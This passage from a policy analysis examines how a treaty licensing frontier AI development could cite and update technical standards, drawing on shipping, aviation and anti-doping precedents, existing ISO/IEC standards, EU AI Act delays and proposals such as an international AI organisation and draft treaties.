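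The table also assumes that states wait until the treaty period ends before they change their own rules, but they can start earlier. Singapore's maritime authority (MPA) announced in *SC No. 8 of 2026* (2026) that amendments adopted in May 2026 would enter into force on 1 January 2028 and that national regulations would give effect to them. If states prepare their rules during the treaty period, the SOLAS total falls to 36 + 30 = 66 months and the aviation total falls to 36 + 6 = 42 months, the same as for an undated reference. The three months in which governments can object would then add nothing to the aviation total. That is a strong argument for including them, since an undated reference gives governments no chance to object.

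However, six months may be too short for some countries to adopt a new edition. A country like the United States, which would probably have to adopt each edition by regulation, could easily need a year or more.

AI developers move much faster than this. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Release counts exaggerate the problem, because a good test can cover many models before it needs revision. A fairer measure is the compute needed for a given capability, which falls by a factor of 3 each year at the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 47 (3^3.5) over 42 months and 729 (3^6) over 72 months. Any compute threshold in the standard would be badly out of date even under the fastest procedure in the table.

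Not every part of a standard needs 36 months of drafting. WADA updates its Prohibited List every year after wide consultation, and the Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* already links to the 2027 edition. The Code changes only about once every six years. An AI standard could be split the same way, into a document on who tests models and how, which would change slowly, and a yearly list of dangerous capabilities and pass marks. If drafting took 12 months and national changes that overlap with the treaty period took 6, a new list would reach licences in 18 months. Over that time, compute needs would fall by a factor of about 5 at Barnett's slow rate, which is still a lot but more manageable.

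WADA's list has two other features that reduce the need for revision. Its entry for anabolic steroids names dozens of drugs and also covers others with "a similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)", so a chemist cannot escape the ban by slightly altering a molecule. A licence criterion could also cover capabilities equivalent to those it names, though developers would be less certain about what counted. WADA also runs a monitoring programme for substances it has not banned but wants to watch. Authorities could similarly require developers to run new AI tests and report the results before anyone sets a pass mark.

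### When the new edition is weaker

Fast updating is a drawback if a revision weakens protection. Developers might persuade the standards body to drop a test by arguing that it raises too many false alarms. Under an undated reference, the weaker edition becomes the treaty's minimum as soon as it is published. States could keep the old test for their own developers, but they could no longer complain under the treaty if another state dropped it.

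The existing procedures offer little protection against this. Under the anti-doping convention, WADA can remove a substance by the same procedure it uses to add one. A state that refuses the change keeps the old list but cannot hold other states to it.

To prevent revised standards from automatically weakening its requirements, a licensing treaty could include a clause such as "A revision that lowers the level of protection shall bind the Parties only after the Conference of the Parties has approved it." It is harder to decide whether a revision lowers protection. For example, a new edition might replace three old tests with one that detects more dangerous models but misses a few that the old tests detected. An independent scientific panel could assess the change, and the parties could vote whenever the panel was unsure.

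If a test turned out to predict nothing, such a clause would make developers keep paying for it until the parties met. The treaty could let an authority use the new test immediately if the panel found it at least as good as the old one.

### Withdrawal and sudden discovery

The HAWK case shows how suddenly a standard can lose its value. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which prove that a file comes from its stated author and that nobody has altered it. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One researcher and an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found the attack in 60 hours of model work for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day (PostQuantum.com,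 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the withdrawal was easy. If a licensing treaty had already cited a security standard that required developers to sign their model weights with HAWK, a dated reference would keep requiring the broken method until the parties amended the treaty. An undated reference would follow a corrected edition, but at the pace in the table that edition would reach licences 42 months after the attack. If the standards body withdrew the standard without replacing it, the clause would refer to a document with no current edition. A tribunal might then decide that the last edition still applied, or that no requirement was left.

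The treaty should therefore state what happens when a referenced standard is withdrawn. By default, the other licence criteria should stay in force, and authorities should be obliged to require a substitute that gives at least equal protection. Standards bodies can make this easier by approving alternatives in advance. The US standards agency NIST has done this for digital signatures, approving a backup method that relies on different mathematics from its main one. A testing body could likewise keep a reserve set of questions in case the first set leaks.

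SOLAS's emergency route is slow. After a serious accident or near miss, IMO can adopt an amendment outside the four-year cycle, but the treaty's 18-month minimum still applies. In aviation, national authorities respond fastest. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash in five months, in March 2019, without waiting for a new ICAO standard.

A licensing treaty first needs to let every national authority suspend a licence as soon as it has good evidence that a required test or security measure has failed. But an authority that depends on one large developer may hesitate, so the treaty could also let a small technical committee issue interim rules that bind all parties within, say, two weeks.

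States would worry that rivals could use this power to stop a competitor's training run. To limit abuse, interim rules could apply to all developers alike, require a written finding from the scientific panel and lapse after six months unless the parties confirm them. The confirmation would have to last until the new edition arrived, because renewing a rule every six months during a 42-month revision would take six votes after the first period, and opponents could end the rule by winning any one of them.

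HAWK is also an unusually clear case because other experts can check a mathematical attack. If a researcher reported that a capability test missed a dangerous model, the developer might reply that the researcher's setup was unrealistic. An interim rule would then rest on disputed evidence, which is a reason to make it short-lived and reversible, but not to omit it.

### Licences granted under an old edition

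When a new edition takes effect, some developers will hold valid licences under the old one. The transport treaties handle this in several ways. SOLAS generally exempts existing ships, including those already well under construction, from structural changes. IMO is stricter about equipment that owners can replace. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* (2026) describes a ban on firefighting foams containing PFOS, a hazardous chemical. New ships had to comply from 1 January 2026, and existing ships must comply by their first survey after that date.

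Article 42 of the Chicago Convention temporarily exempts existing licence holders from new personnel standards. A new standard does not apply to anyone first licensed before the first anniversary of its adoption, but it does apply to every licence still valid five years after adoption.

Five years would be far too long for AI. The exemption for ships' structures also fits poorly, because rebuilding a hull is very expensive, while a developer can run another test on an existing model. The foam rule is a better precedent. A licensing treaty could require a developer to meet the new edition at its next scheduled test, or within three months if no test is due sooner.

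State A's training run from the earlier example is a harder case, because it had already passed some of the points at which the 2031 edition required tests. If the developer had saved copies of the model from those points, it could test them and carry out the remaining tests on schedule. If not, the authority could allow the run to finish but require fuller testing before release.

Any exemption for existing licences also encourages developers to apply early. To avoid a limit on nitrogen oxide emissions that took effect in 2016, shipyards laid keels early for ships they finished much later. A developer could similarly start a small training run just before a stricter edition took effect and expand it afterwards. Setting a date when all old licences expire would remove most of the benefit of applying early.

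The old and new editions of a standard may both need to remain in use for a while. New IMO standards for the ladders and other equipment that harbour pilots use to board ships take effect in January 2028, but MPA's *SC No. 07 of 2025* (2025) reports a plan to revoke the old ones in April 2030. An overlap of 27 months would be too long for a test of dangerous capabilities, but a few months would give evaluators time to prepare.

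### Expiry dates

An expiry date would force the parties to reconsider a standard even if nobody proposed a revision. ISO's five-yearly review is weaker because a committee can confirm the old text. If an edition lapsed after three years unless the parties renewed it, developers could no longer keep an easy test in force by blocking its replacement.

The treaty must also specify what applies after the expiry date. If licensing continued without any test, developers would have even more reason to block a replacement. If all licensing stopped, they would want an agreement quickly, but a group of states opposed to frontier AI could halt it everywhere by refusing to renew the standard.

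A better fallback would keep the expired tests as a minimum and require each authority to add any precautions that current science required, as German nuclear law did in the *Kalkar* case. Authorities would reach different conclusions, so licences would become less uniform the longer the deadlock lasted. Developers would dislike that uncertainty and might therefore support a new edition. With 36 months of drafting and a three-year expiry date, though, the standards body would have to start each edition the day it published the previous one.

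## Whether existing AI standards could serve as licence criteria

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The best-known ones cover how an organisation should manage its AI work. They offer little help in deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to train or release, which a licensing authority would also have to do.

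### What the main ISO/IEC standards require

| Standard | Contents | Certificate for developers? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for managing AI work | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Requirements for firms that certify others under ISO/IEC 42001 | No |

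Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave out any it can show it does not need. The company also decides how much risk to accept. An outside auditor checks the company's documents and practices, returns every year, and repeats the full audit after three years.

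The certificate covers only the activities in its stated scope. A developer could certify the service it sells to customers and leave out the team that trains new models, which is the team a licensing authority would care about most.

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists it as a source of methods for companies implementing ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42005 covers when to assess an AI system's effects, whom to consider and what to record. Both are guidance and mostly use "should", whereas ISO uses "shall" for requirements. A treaty that obliged developers to comply with ISO/IEC 23894 would therefore give them almost no requirements that they could breach.

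ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. This partly answers the complaint that nobody oversees the auditors, but it does not change what they check, which is still the management system.

SC 42's newer ISO/IEC 42119 series comes closer to model testing. It includes an overview of AI testing, a project on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and another on the quality of systems that generate text. Roberts and Ziosi note that the committee has also been updating its basic vocabulary standard to cover advanced AI. Common terms and methods would make test reports easier to compare, but an authority would still have to decide which biological tasks to set and how many a model may complete before it fails the test.

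### Process standards and performance standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, meaning that it requires a firm to have procedures. A performance standard sets a result that the firm or its product must achieve. For fire doors, a process standard might require the factory to inspect every batch and keep records, while a performance standard would require the door to hold back a fire for 30 minutes.

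Suppose Developer A refuses to release any model that gives novices real help with making a pathogen, while Developer B releases such models because it thinks its rivals will do so anyway. Both could hold the same certificate if they assess the risk, get senior managers to approve the decision and review it every year.

Fort (2024), *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, also includes measurement standards in its classification, which specify how to measure something. It groups these with testing and performance standards because they overlap so much. A licensing treaty would do better to keep them apart. Engineers can agree on how to heat the furnace for a fire-door test, but whether a door that lasts 30 minutes is safe enough depends partly on how much risk the public will accept.

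Standards bodies have good reasons to start with process standards, because the same text can serve a bank, a hospital and an AI developer, and it doesn't go out of date with each new model. Fort found that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology and were moving on to process and management, with more work still needed on measurement and testing. But process standards age slowly largely because they leave out model capabilities, which change fastest.

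Performance standards have their own weakness in that companies can design products to suit the test, as cigarette manufacturers could with the ISO smoking machine. A licence would probably need both a required result and a procedure for detecting when that result is no longer meaningful.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it has procedures for checking its AI systems and follows them, but it may have chosen the tests itself. The main ISO/IEC standards do not list the dangerous capabilities to test for, specify the tools and number of attempts a model gets, or set a pass mark.

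The science of evaluating AI models is young. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. They quote the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, as stating in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

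Test results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them all may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. A licensing body could therefore use a set of questions to clear a weak model with little effort, but not to decide whether a strong one deserves a licence.

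Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial in which some novices get help from the model and others do not. Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in task unaided, the trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting whether the model doubles that rate to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 in each group, the most likely outcome is roughly one success without the model and two with it, a difference indistinguishable from chance. A standard that required a trial without setting a minimum size would let developers pass by running one too small to detect a real effect.

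Because the tests are this weak, the burden of proof could decide most cases. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. A workable criterion would have to fall somewhere between requiring full proof of safety, which no developer could provide through evaluations alone, and requiring the authority to prove danger, in which case it could seldom refuse a licence.

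### Protecting model weights

ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security management, is older and much more widely used than any AI standard. It is also a process standard, under which a company assesses its own security risks and chooses controls to match, and an auditor checks that it has done so. The certificate doesn't show whether the company could protect its model weights from a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

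Performance standards do exist for smaller security products. ISO/IEC 19790 defines four levels of protection for cryptographic modules, the devices and software that hold secret keys, and laboratories test products against them. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed a similar scheme for protecting model weights. Its five levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, and a developer at the highest level should be able to withstand the most capable states. RAND is not a standards body, though, and the top level would be hard to test because few people outside intelligence services could mount a realistic attack.

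Some parts of weight security are easy to measure. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte (10^12 bytes) and the servers that hold them can send out no more than 1 megabyte (10^6 bytes) a second in total. Copying the weights over the network would take at least 10^12 / 10^6 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, which gives the security team a chance to notice. An inspector could check this limit fairly quickly. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the standard would also need rules on physical access.

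### Reporting incidents and shutting models down

ISO/IEC 42001 includes a control that calls for a plan to tell users about incidents. A certified company has therefore probably thought about what it would tell them. But it has not shown whether it would report to a public authority, how soon it would report, or whether it would count a near miss as an incident.

Governments have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents without waiting for a standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives signatories 2 days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. California's 2025 frontier AI law generally allows 15 days. An authority can check whether a deadline was met by comparing two dates, without any science of evaluation.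 Incident response plans are also on NIST's list of urgent topics ready for standardisation, which Fort reproduces.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. A common format for incident reports would be especially useful under a treaty, because a fault that one developer finds may also affect models licensed elsewhere.

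Shutdown is harder to standardise than reporting. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability published in 2024, covers how people can observe the state of an automated system and take control of it. But a frontier developer may run thousands of copies of a model in several data centres, so a licence would need a time limit and a drill. For example, the developer might have to stop every copy within 15 minutes of an unannounced order. Even 300 successful drills in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 1%. The developer also cannot switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded or a thief has taken, so a shutdown rule is of little use without good protection of the weights.

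### The EU's wait for harmonised standards

The EU AI Act is the largest current test of an AI law that relies on technical standards. The Act sets outcomes for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and legislators expected standards writers to supply the technical methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. A company that uses its own methods instead of the standards gets no presumption of conformity.

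The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. It updated the request in June 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for most of the standards.

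As of late October 2026, only one existing AI standard had legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took about 41 months, five more than ISO's slowest drafting track.

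EN 18286 is a process standard for the quality management system that article 17 of the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It does make article 17 easier to comply with, but the harmonised standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, which deal more directly with how a system behaves, were still unfinished in October.

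The EU could not simply use ISO/IEC 42001 instead. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the AI Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 42001 is built around an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. A treaty that cited ISO/IEC 42001 because it was available would have the same problem.

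Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, gives several reasons for the delay. The committee is one of the largest in European standardisation and has to reach consensus, and hundreds of experts argued about working methods and who could take part. The Commission also asked for standards in areas where no state of the art existed. More money and staff might shorten the arguments, but they would not quickly produce methods that did not yet exist.

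The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission on 27 November for more openness about how these standards are developed.

### What legislators did about the delay

In late 2025 the Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, and their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026. According to its preamble, the rules were postponed because standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities were late.

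| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date | Harmonised standards in force, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | EN 18286 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | EN 18286 |

A licensing treaty should copy the fixed dates. If the duty began only when a standard was ready, a developer could delay it by obstructing the standards committee. But the treaty would need fallback criteria in case the standard was not ready by the fixed date. Harmonised standards are optional under the Act, so the high-risk rules could in principle have applied on time, but legislators thought it unreasonable to enforce them without the standards. Governments would be under even more pressure to postpone a licensing duty,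 because without usable criteria nobody could lawfully train a frontier model.

The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a company that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the Omnibus only bought time. This seems fair about standards, since the missing methods still have to be developed.

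Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, and these give the same presumption of conformity. Yet the preamble to the Omnibus lists common specifications among the things that were late. An authority that drafts the criteria itself avoids the committee's arguments, but it still needs people who know how to write the test.

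In October 2026 the Commission proposed a wider reform that aims to cut the average time to set a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still longer than EN 18286 took. The proposal would also allow wider use of outside specifications and let other organisations contribute. These changes would probably matter more for frontier AI, since the best test methods may come from outside CEN and CENELEC.

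### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU has no harmonised standards for the models that a licensing treaty would cover, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the code of practice first. The code has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

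Independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in about ten months, with input from companies, civil society and others. The European Commission published it in July 2025 and describes it as a voluntary tool with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the EU AI Act.

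A developer can use the code to show that it complies, but the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. A treaty could give such a code more force by citing it, but companies that had refused to sign the code might object to having its terms imposed on them.

Most of the safety chapter sets process duties. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people responsible enough resources, and to promote a healthy risk culture. More than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was still examining how to interpret the commitment. The report's detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities should help, but two inspectors could easily disagree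 about whether a company's risk culture was healthy.

The code took ten months to write, compared with 41 for a standard, which suggests that a small group of experts can work much faster than a standards committee. But the experts avoided much of the difficulty of writing a performance standard by letting developers choose many of their own tests and define how much risk is acceptable.

### Government institutes as authors of test methods

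Fort argues that AI safety institutes are well placed to contribute to standards because they have technical staff and government authority, and can bring companies and researchers together. Some also test frontier models themselves, so they quickly see when a method stops working. The institutes do not rely on selling documents for income, so they could publish test methods free of charge.

Fort compares three groups of countries that could cooperate on standards through their institutes. Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, a summit statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU, would be fast and expert but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A group that included the United States and China would be in the middle on speed and legitimacy. Fort rates the broad membership of SC 42 highest on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

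Fort would assign safety thresholds to the first group because like-minded countries can agree on how much risk to accept. That makes sense for voluntary cooperation, but under a binding treaty, legitimacy matters most for thresholds because they would determine whether developers in other countries could train models at all. For the second group, Fort suggests incident response plans, which fit a treaty better because rivals can share a reporting procedure without agreeing on acceptable risk. For the third, Fort suggests shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but NIST lists interpretability among the topics that need more basic research first.

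AI safety institutes have weak standing as international standards bodies, partly because outsiders have no right to join their network. Each institute also depends on the government that funds it. In June 2025, the new US administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. ISO and IEC do not depend on one country's elections.

Institutes could pass their work to ISO and IEC by several routes:

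- Staff can join their country's delegation to SC 42, which gives them a part in the drafting but ties them to the normal timetable.
- An institute can prepare a first draft and hand it over. NIST has tried this with "zero drafts", which it opens to public comment before a standards body takes them up.
- A national standards body can submit a finished document under the fast-track procedure, which skips the early drafting and goes almost directly to a vote.

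The fast track would save the most time, but the countries voting on the text would have had little influence on it. Using the fast track for a test that only a few governments helped design could revive the complaints about legitimacy that ISO's procedure is supposed to prevent.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend partnerships in which newer institutions would write detailed technical specifications under an ISO/IEC standard. For example, an SC 42 standard might require a developer to test whether its model can help users with biological weapons, and one of the newer institutions would maintain the current test.

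A treaty that cited the ISO/IEC standard would also incorporate the reference inside it. Parties that had accepted revisions by ISO and IEC would then also be bound by revisions from an institute that the treaty never mentioned and in which most of them had no vote. The treaty should therefore name the institute, or the network of institutes, and state what it may change without the parties' approval.

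### What is ready to standardise

The case for waiting is strongest for capability tests. If a committee fixed a test now, developers would optimise for it, and a pass could give the public more confidence than the science supports. A developer whose licensed model caused harm could also cite the official standard in its defence. Smith's account of the European delays adds a practical objection, since a committee can spend years on a request for something nobody yet knows how to do.

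Supporters of early minimum standards can answer that waiting has drawbacks too, and several useful requirements don't depend on evaluation science. Authorities can already check whether a developer encrypts its weights, restricts access to them, reports serious incidents within a set number of days and can stop its own servers on request. Existing laws and codes contain versions of some of these duties.

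The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the objection that the science is immature applies mostly to pass marks for dangerous capabilities. Standards for reporting deadlines and basic security could come first, though neither is quite finished. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, including near misses, and on which attackers a developer must be able to resist. A first security standard might reasonably cover criminals and insiders and leave protection against states for a later edition, but developers who had paid to meet the first edition might resist the later one.

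Even for capability tests, a standard could already prescribe what a report must contain, such as the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the prompts and any failed runs. Licensing authorities would then have comparable evidence but no common pass mark. Each would have to judge the results itself, perhaps with an institute's advice, so two authorities could reach opposite decisions on the same report.

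## Who would write the standards under proposed AI agreements

Existing standards leave the pass mark for a dangerous-capability test to whoever issues the licence, so a treaty has to specify who sets it. Proposals for AI agreements assign this job to a new international organisation, a technical body inside the treaty, the government AI institutes that already exist, or each state's own authorities. The choice affects how much the people writing the standards would know, how quickly they could act, how far states could overrule them and how easily companies could influence them.

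### An organisation that certifies states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies. Their plan leaves out military AI and has four steps:

- The IAIO writes minimum standards for AI firms, data centres and national regulators.
- Each state puts the standards into its own law, and its regulator issues the licences.
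- The IAIO audits each state, checking both its law and its ability to enforce it.
- States refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and may also refuse to sell them AI chips.

Under one proposal, regulators would license large models (for example, those that take more than 10^24 FLOP to train), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The data-centre licence would help enforce the other two, because an operator could lose it for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer.

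The audit is modeled on the assessments of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and assesses countries on both their laws and 11 practical outcomes. A similar audit for AI could identify a state that had copied every standard into law but employed no inspectors.

Import bans would enforce certification. If a phone maker in a certified state installed a model from an uncertified state, other certified states would refuse to import the phone, giving the phone maker a strong reason to find another supplier. But a customs officer cannot see where a model came from, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. The bans would also have to withstand complaints under WTO rules.

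The IAIO could certify only states that had written the import ban into their own law. Governments would then punish an uncertified state by default, and would have to make an effort not to. The paper warns that this is risky, because if one very large market left, others might drop the ban too.

Under the IAIO proposal, the organization would not need a treaty to give it authority, because states would comply in order to trade. Without a treaty, though, a state that ignored the standards would lose customers but break no international obligation. A licensing treaty could add that obligation without changing the rest of the design.

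### Where the IAIO would get its expertise

Trager and colleagues believe that a small number of private organisations hold most of the expertise needed to write the standards. They want the IAIO to draw on this expertise in a structured way, as ICAO does when it consults the aviation industry through technical panels. The IAIO would also work with existing initiatives at ISO and IEC, the OECD and the Council of Europe. Trager and colleagues do not divide the work among these bodies. The IAIO could reasonably take management requirements from ISO/IEC 42001, but it would have to write pass marks itself.

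Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, though the paper does not represent their employers' views. The twelve authors call industry capture an ever-present concern and cite the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as a good model for limiting it. The council's members sit in environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power.

If the IAIO divided its votes equally among three chambers representing developers, governments and public-interest groups, developers could not adopt a weak test on their own. But if a new standard needed two thirds of all votes, developers could block a strict one by voting together with just one member of another chamber. Equal chambers would therefore make it easier to stop a bad standard than to replace an outdated one.

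States with frontier developers would want extra influence and might stay out of an agreement without it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves board seats for whichever countries are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO), balanced by seats for other states. They leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. In their view, private bodies tend to act faster but have less legitimacy.

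Secrecy is a harder problem. To set a good compute threshold, the IAIO has to know how efficiently the best developers train their models, which those developers and their governments may not want to reveal. The paper suggests limiting access to this information to a few staff, as the IAEA does with intelligence reports. It also suggests that a state could recommend a standard without explaining why it is necessary. Other states might well refuse to impose a costly criterion on their own companies without an explanation, especially if a rival recommended it.

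### A technical body that answers to the parties

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could destroy humanity. Its *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* borrows mainly from arms control. The authors present the text as an illustration and say they are not experts in international law.

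The draft bans dangerous development instead of licensing it. States would have to prevent such development on their territory, and a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would supervise any AI work that remained lawful. The draft still needs technical thresholds, and its procedure for revising them is the most detailed of any of these proposals.

Under one threshold, the ISIA would monitor any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Each H100 performs up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 perform up to about 1.6 × 10^16. Even at that speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years.

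After a year of improvements in training methods, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in between 12 days and eight months, according to estimates Barnett cites. A ban on frontier research might slow these improvements, but somebody would still have to check the number regularly.

Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the power to change it moves through several hands:

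- The Director-General, who heads the ISIA's technical staff, proposes changes to definitions and safeguards.
- If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research.
- An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, made up of 15 states, approves it.
- The Conference of the Parties, in which every state has one vote, revises the treaty's annexes on the Council's recommendation.

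The Council would have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting by simple majority. Ten members would make a quorum, so six states could approve a new global threshold. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats but no veto, so the ten elected members could outvote them. The United States and China might find that hard to accept.

The emergency power is the nearest equivalent in these proposals to the interim rules a licensing treaty would need if a test suddenly failed. It is mostly useful for lowering thresholds, because a Director-General could easily argue that delay in lowering one was a security risk but would struggle to argue the same for raising one.

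Giving the final decision to the parties makes sense because it can have serious consequences. A lower cluster limit could put thousands of existing data centres under international monitoring at once. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which could lead other states to take protective action. Few governments would let an international official make such decisions permanently. The annotations show a similar concern with keeping powerful states involved. They justify the five permanent seats by arguing that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have failed without the nuclear powers as central partners.

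Still, the paper calls its figures best guesses and says a real agreement would plausibly put such details outside the treaty itself, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to agreements between each country and the IAEA.

Developers have no formal role in this procedure, so they could influence it only through governments or ISIA staff. The procedure's weakness is that the ISIA may struggle to find experts. It could hire people from AI companies at first, but if the treaty succeeded in restricting frontier research, fewer and fewer people would have recent experience of it.

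### Using the institutes that already exist

In their 2025 review of proposed agreements, Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional treaty, under which AI development above a compute threshold could continue only while the risks remained acceptable. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of each model and of its developer's information security and governance. The network could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

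Relying on existing institutes would save the years that states might need to set up a new agency, and some institutes already test frontier models. But the same institutes would help design the tests, judge the results and order developers to pause. An institute would find it hard to notice flaws in a test it had written, and it could order a pause based on a method that no outside body had approved. A licensing treaty could have one group of institutes write the tests and another audit developers, although there may be too few strong institutes for that.

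A state without an institute would have no say in the network unless the treaty gave it one. ISO and IEC have broader membership, but they are too slow for tests that change every year.

Governments have so far given the network a much smaller role. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) recognises that the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, can help make test methods and results more comparable and accessible. It does not give the network authority to set a pass mark or pause a training run.

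### Leaving the choice to national authorities

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

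Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life. An authority could write its own standard or, because of the word "recognized", adopt an ISO standard, another country's test or even an industry group's document. A small authority could borrow from a better-equipped one, and any authority could switch to a better test without waiting for an international vote.

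The Government of the Netherlands' text does not specify which authority is competent for a company that trains a model in one country and sells it in many others. Of the nine companies, only Cohere, Mistral AI and Synthesia have their headquarters in a country whose government signed. OpenAI could face different standards in Britain and France, and its home government, which did not sign, could not settle which one applies. A company might reasonably follow the strictest standard, but it could also argue that only its home authority is competent.

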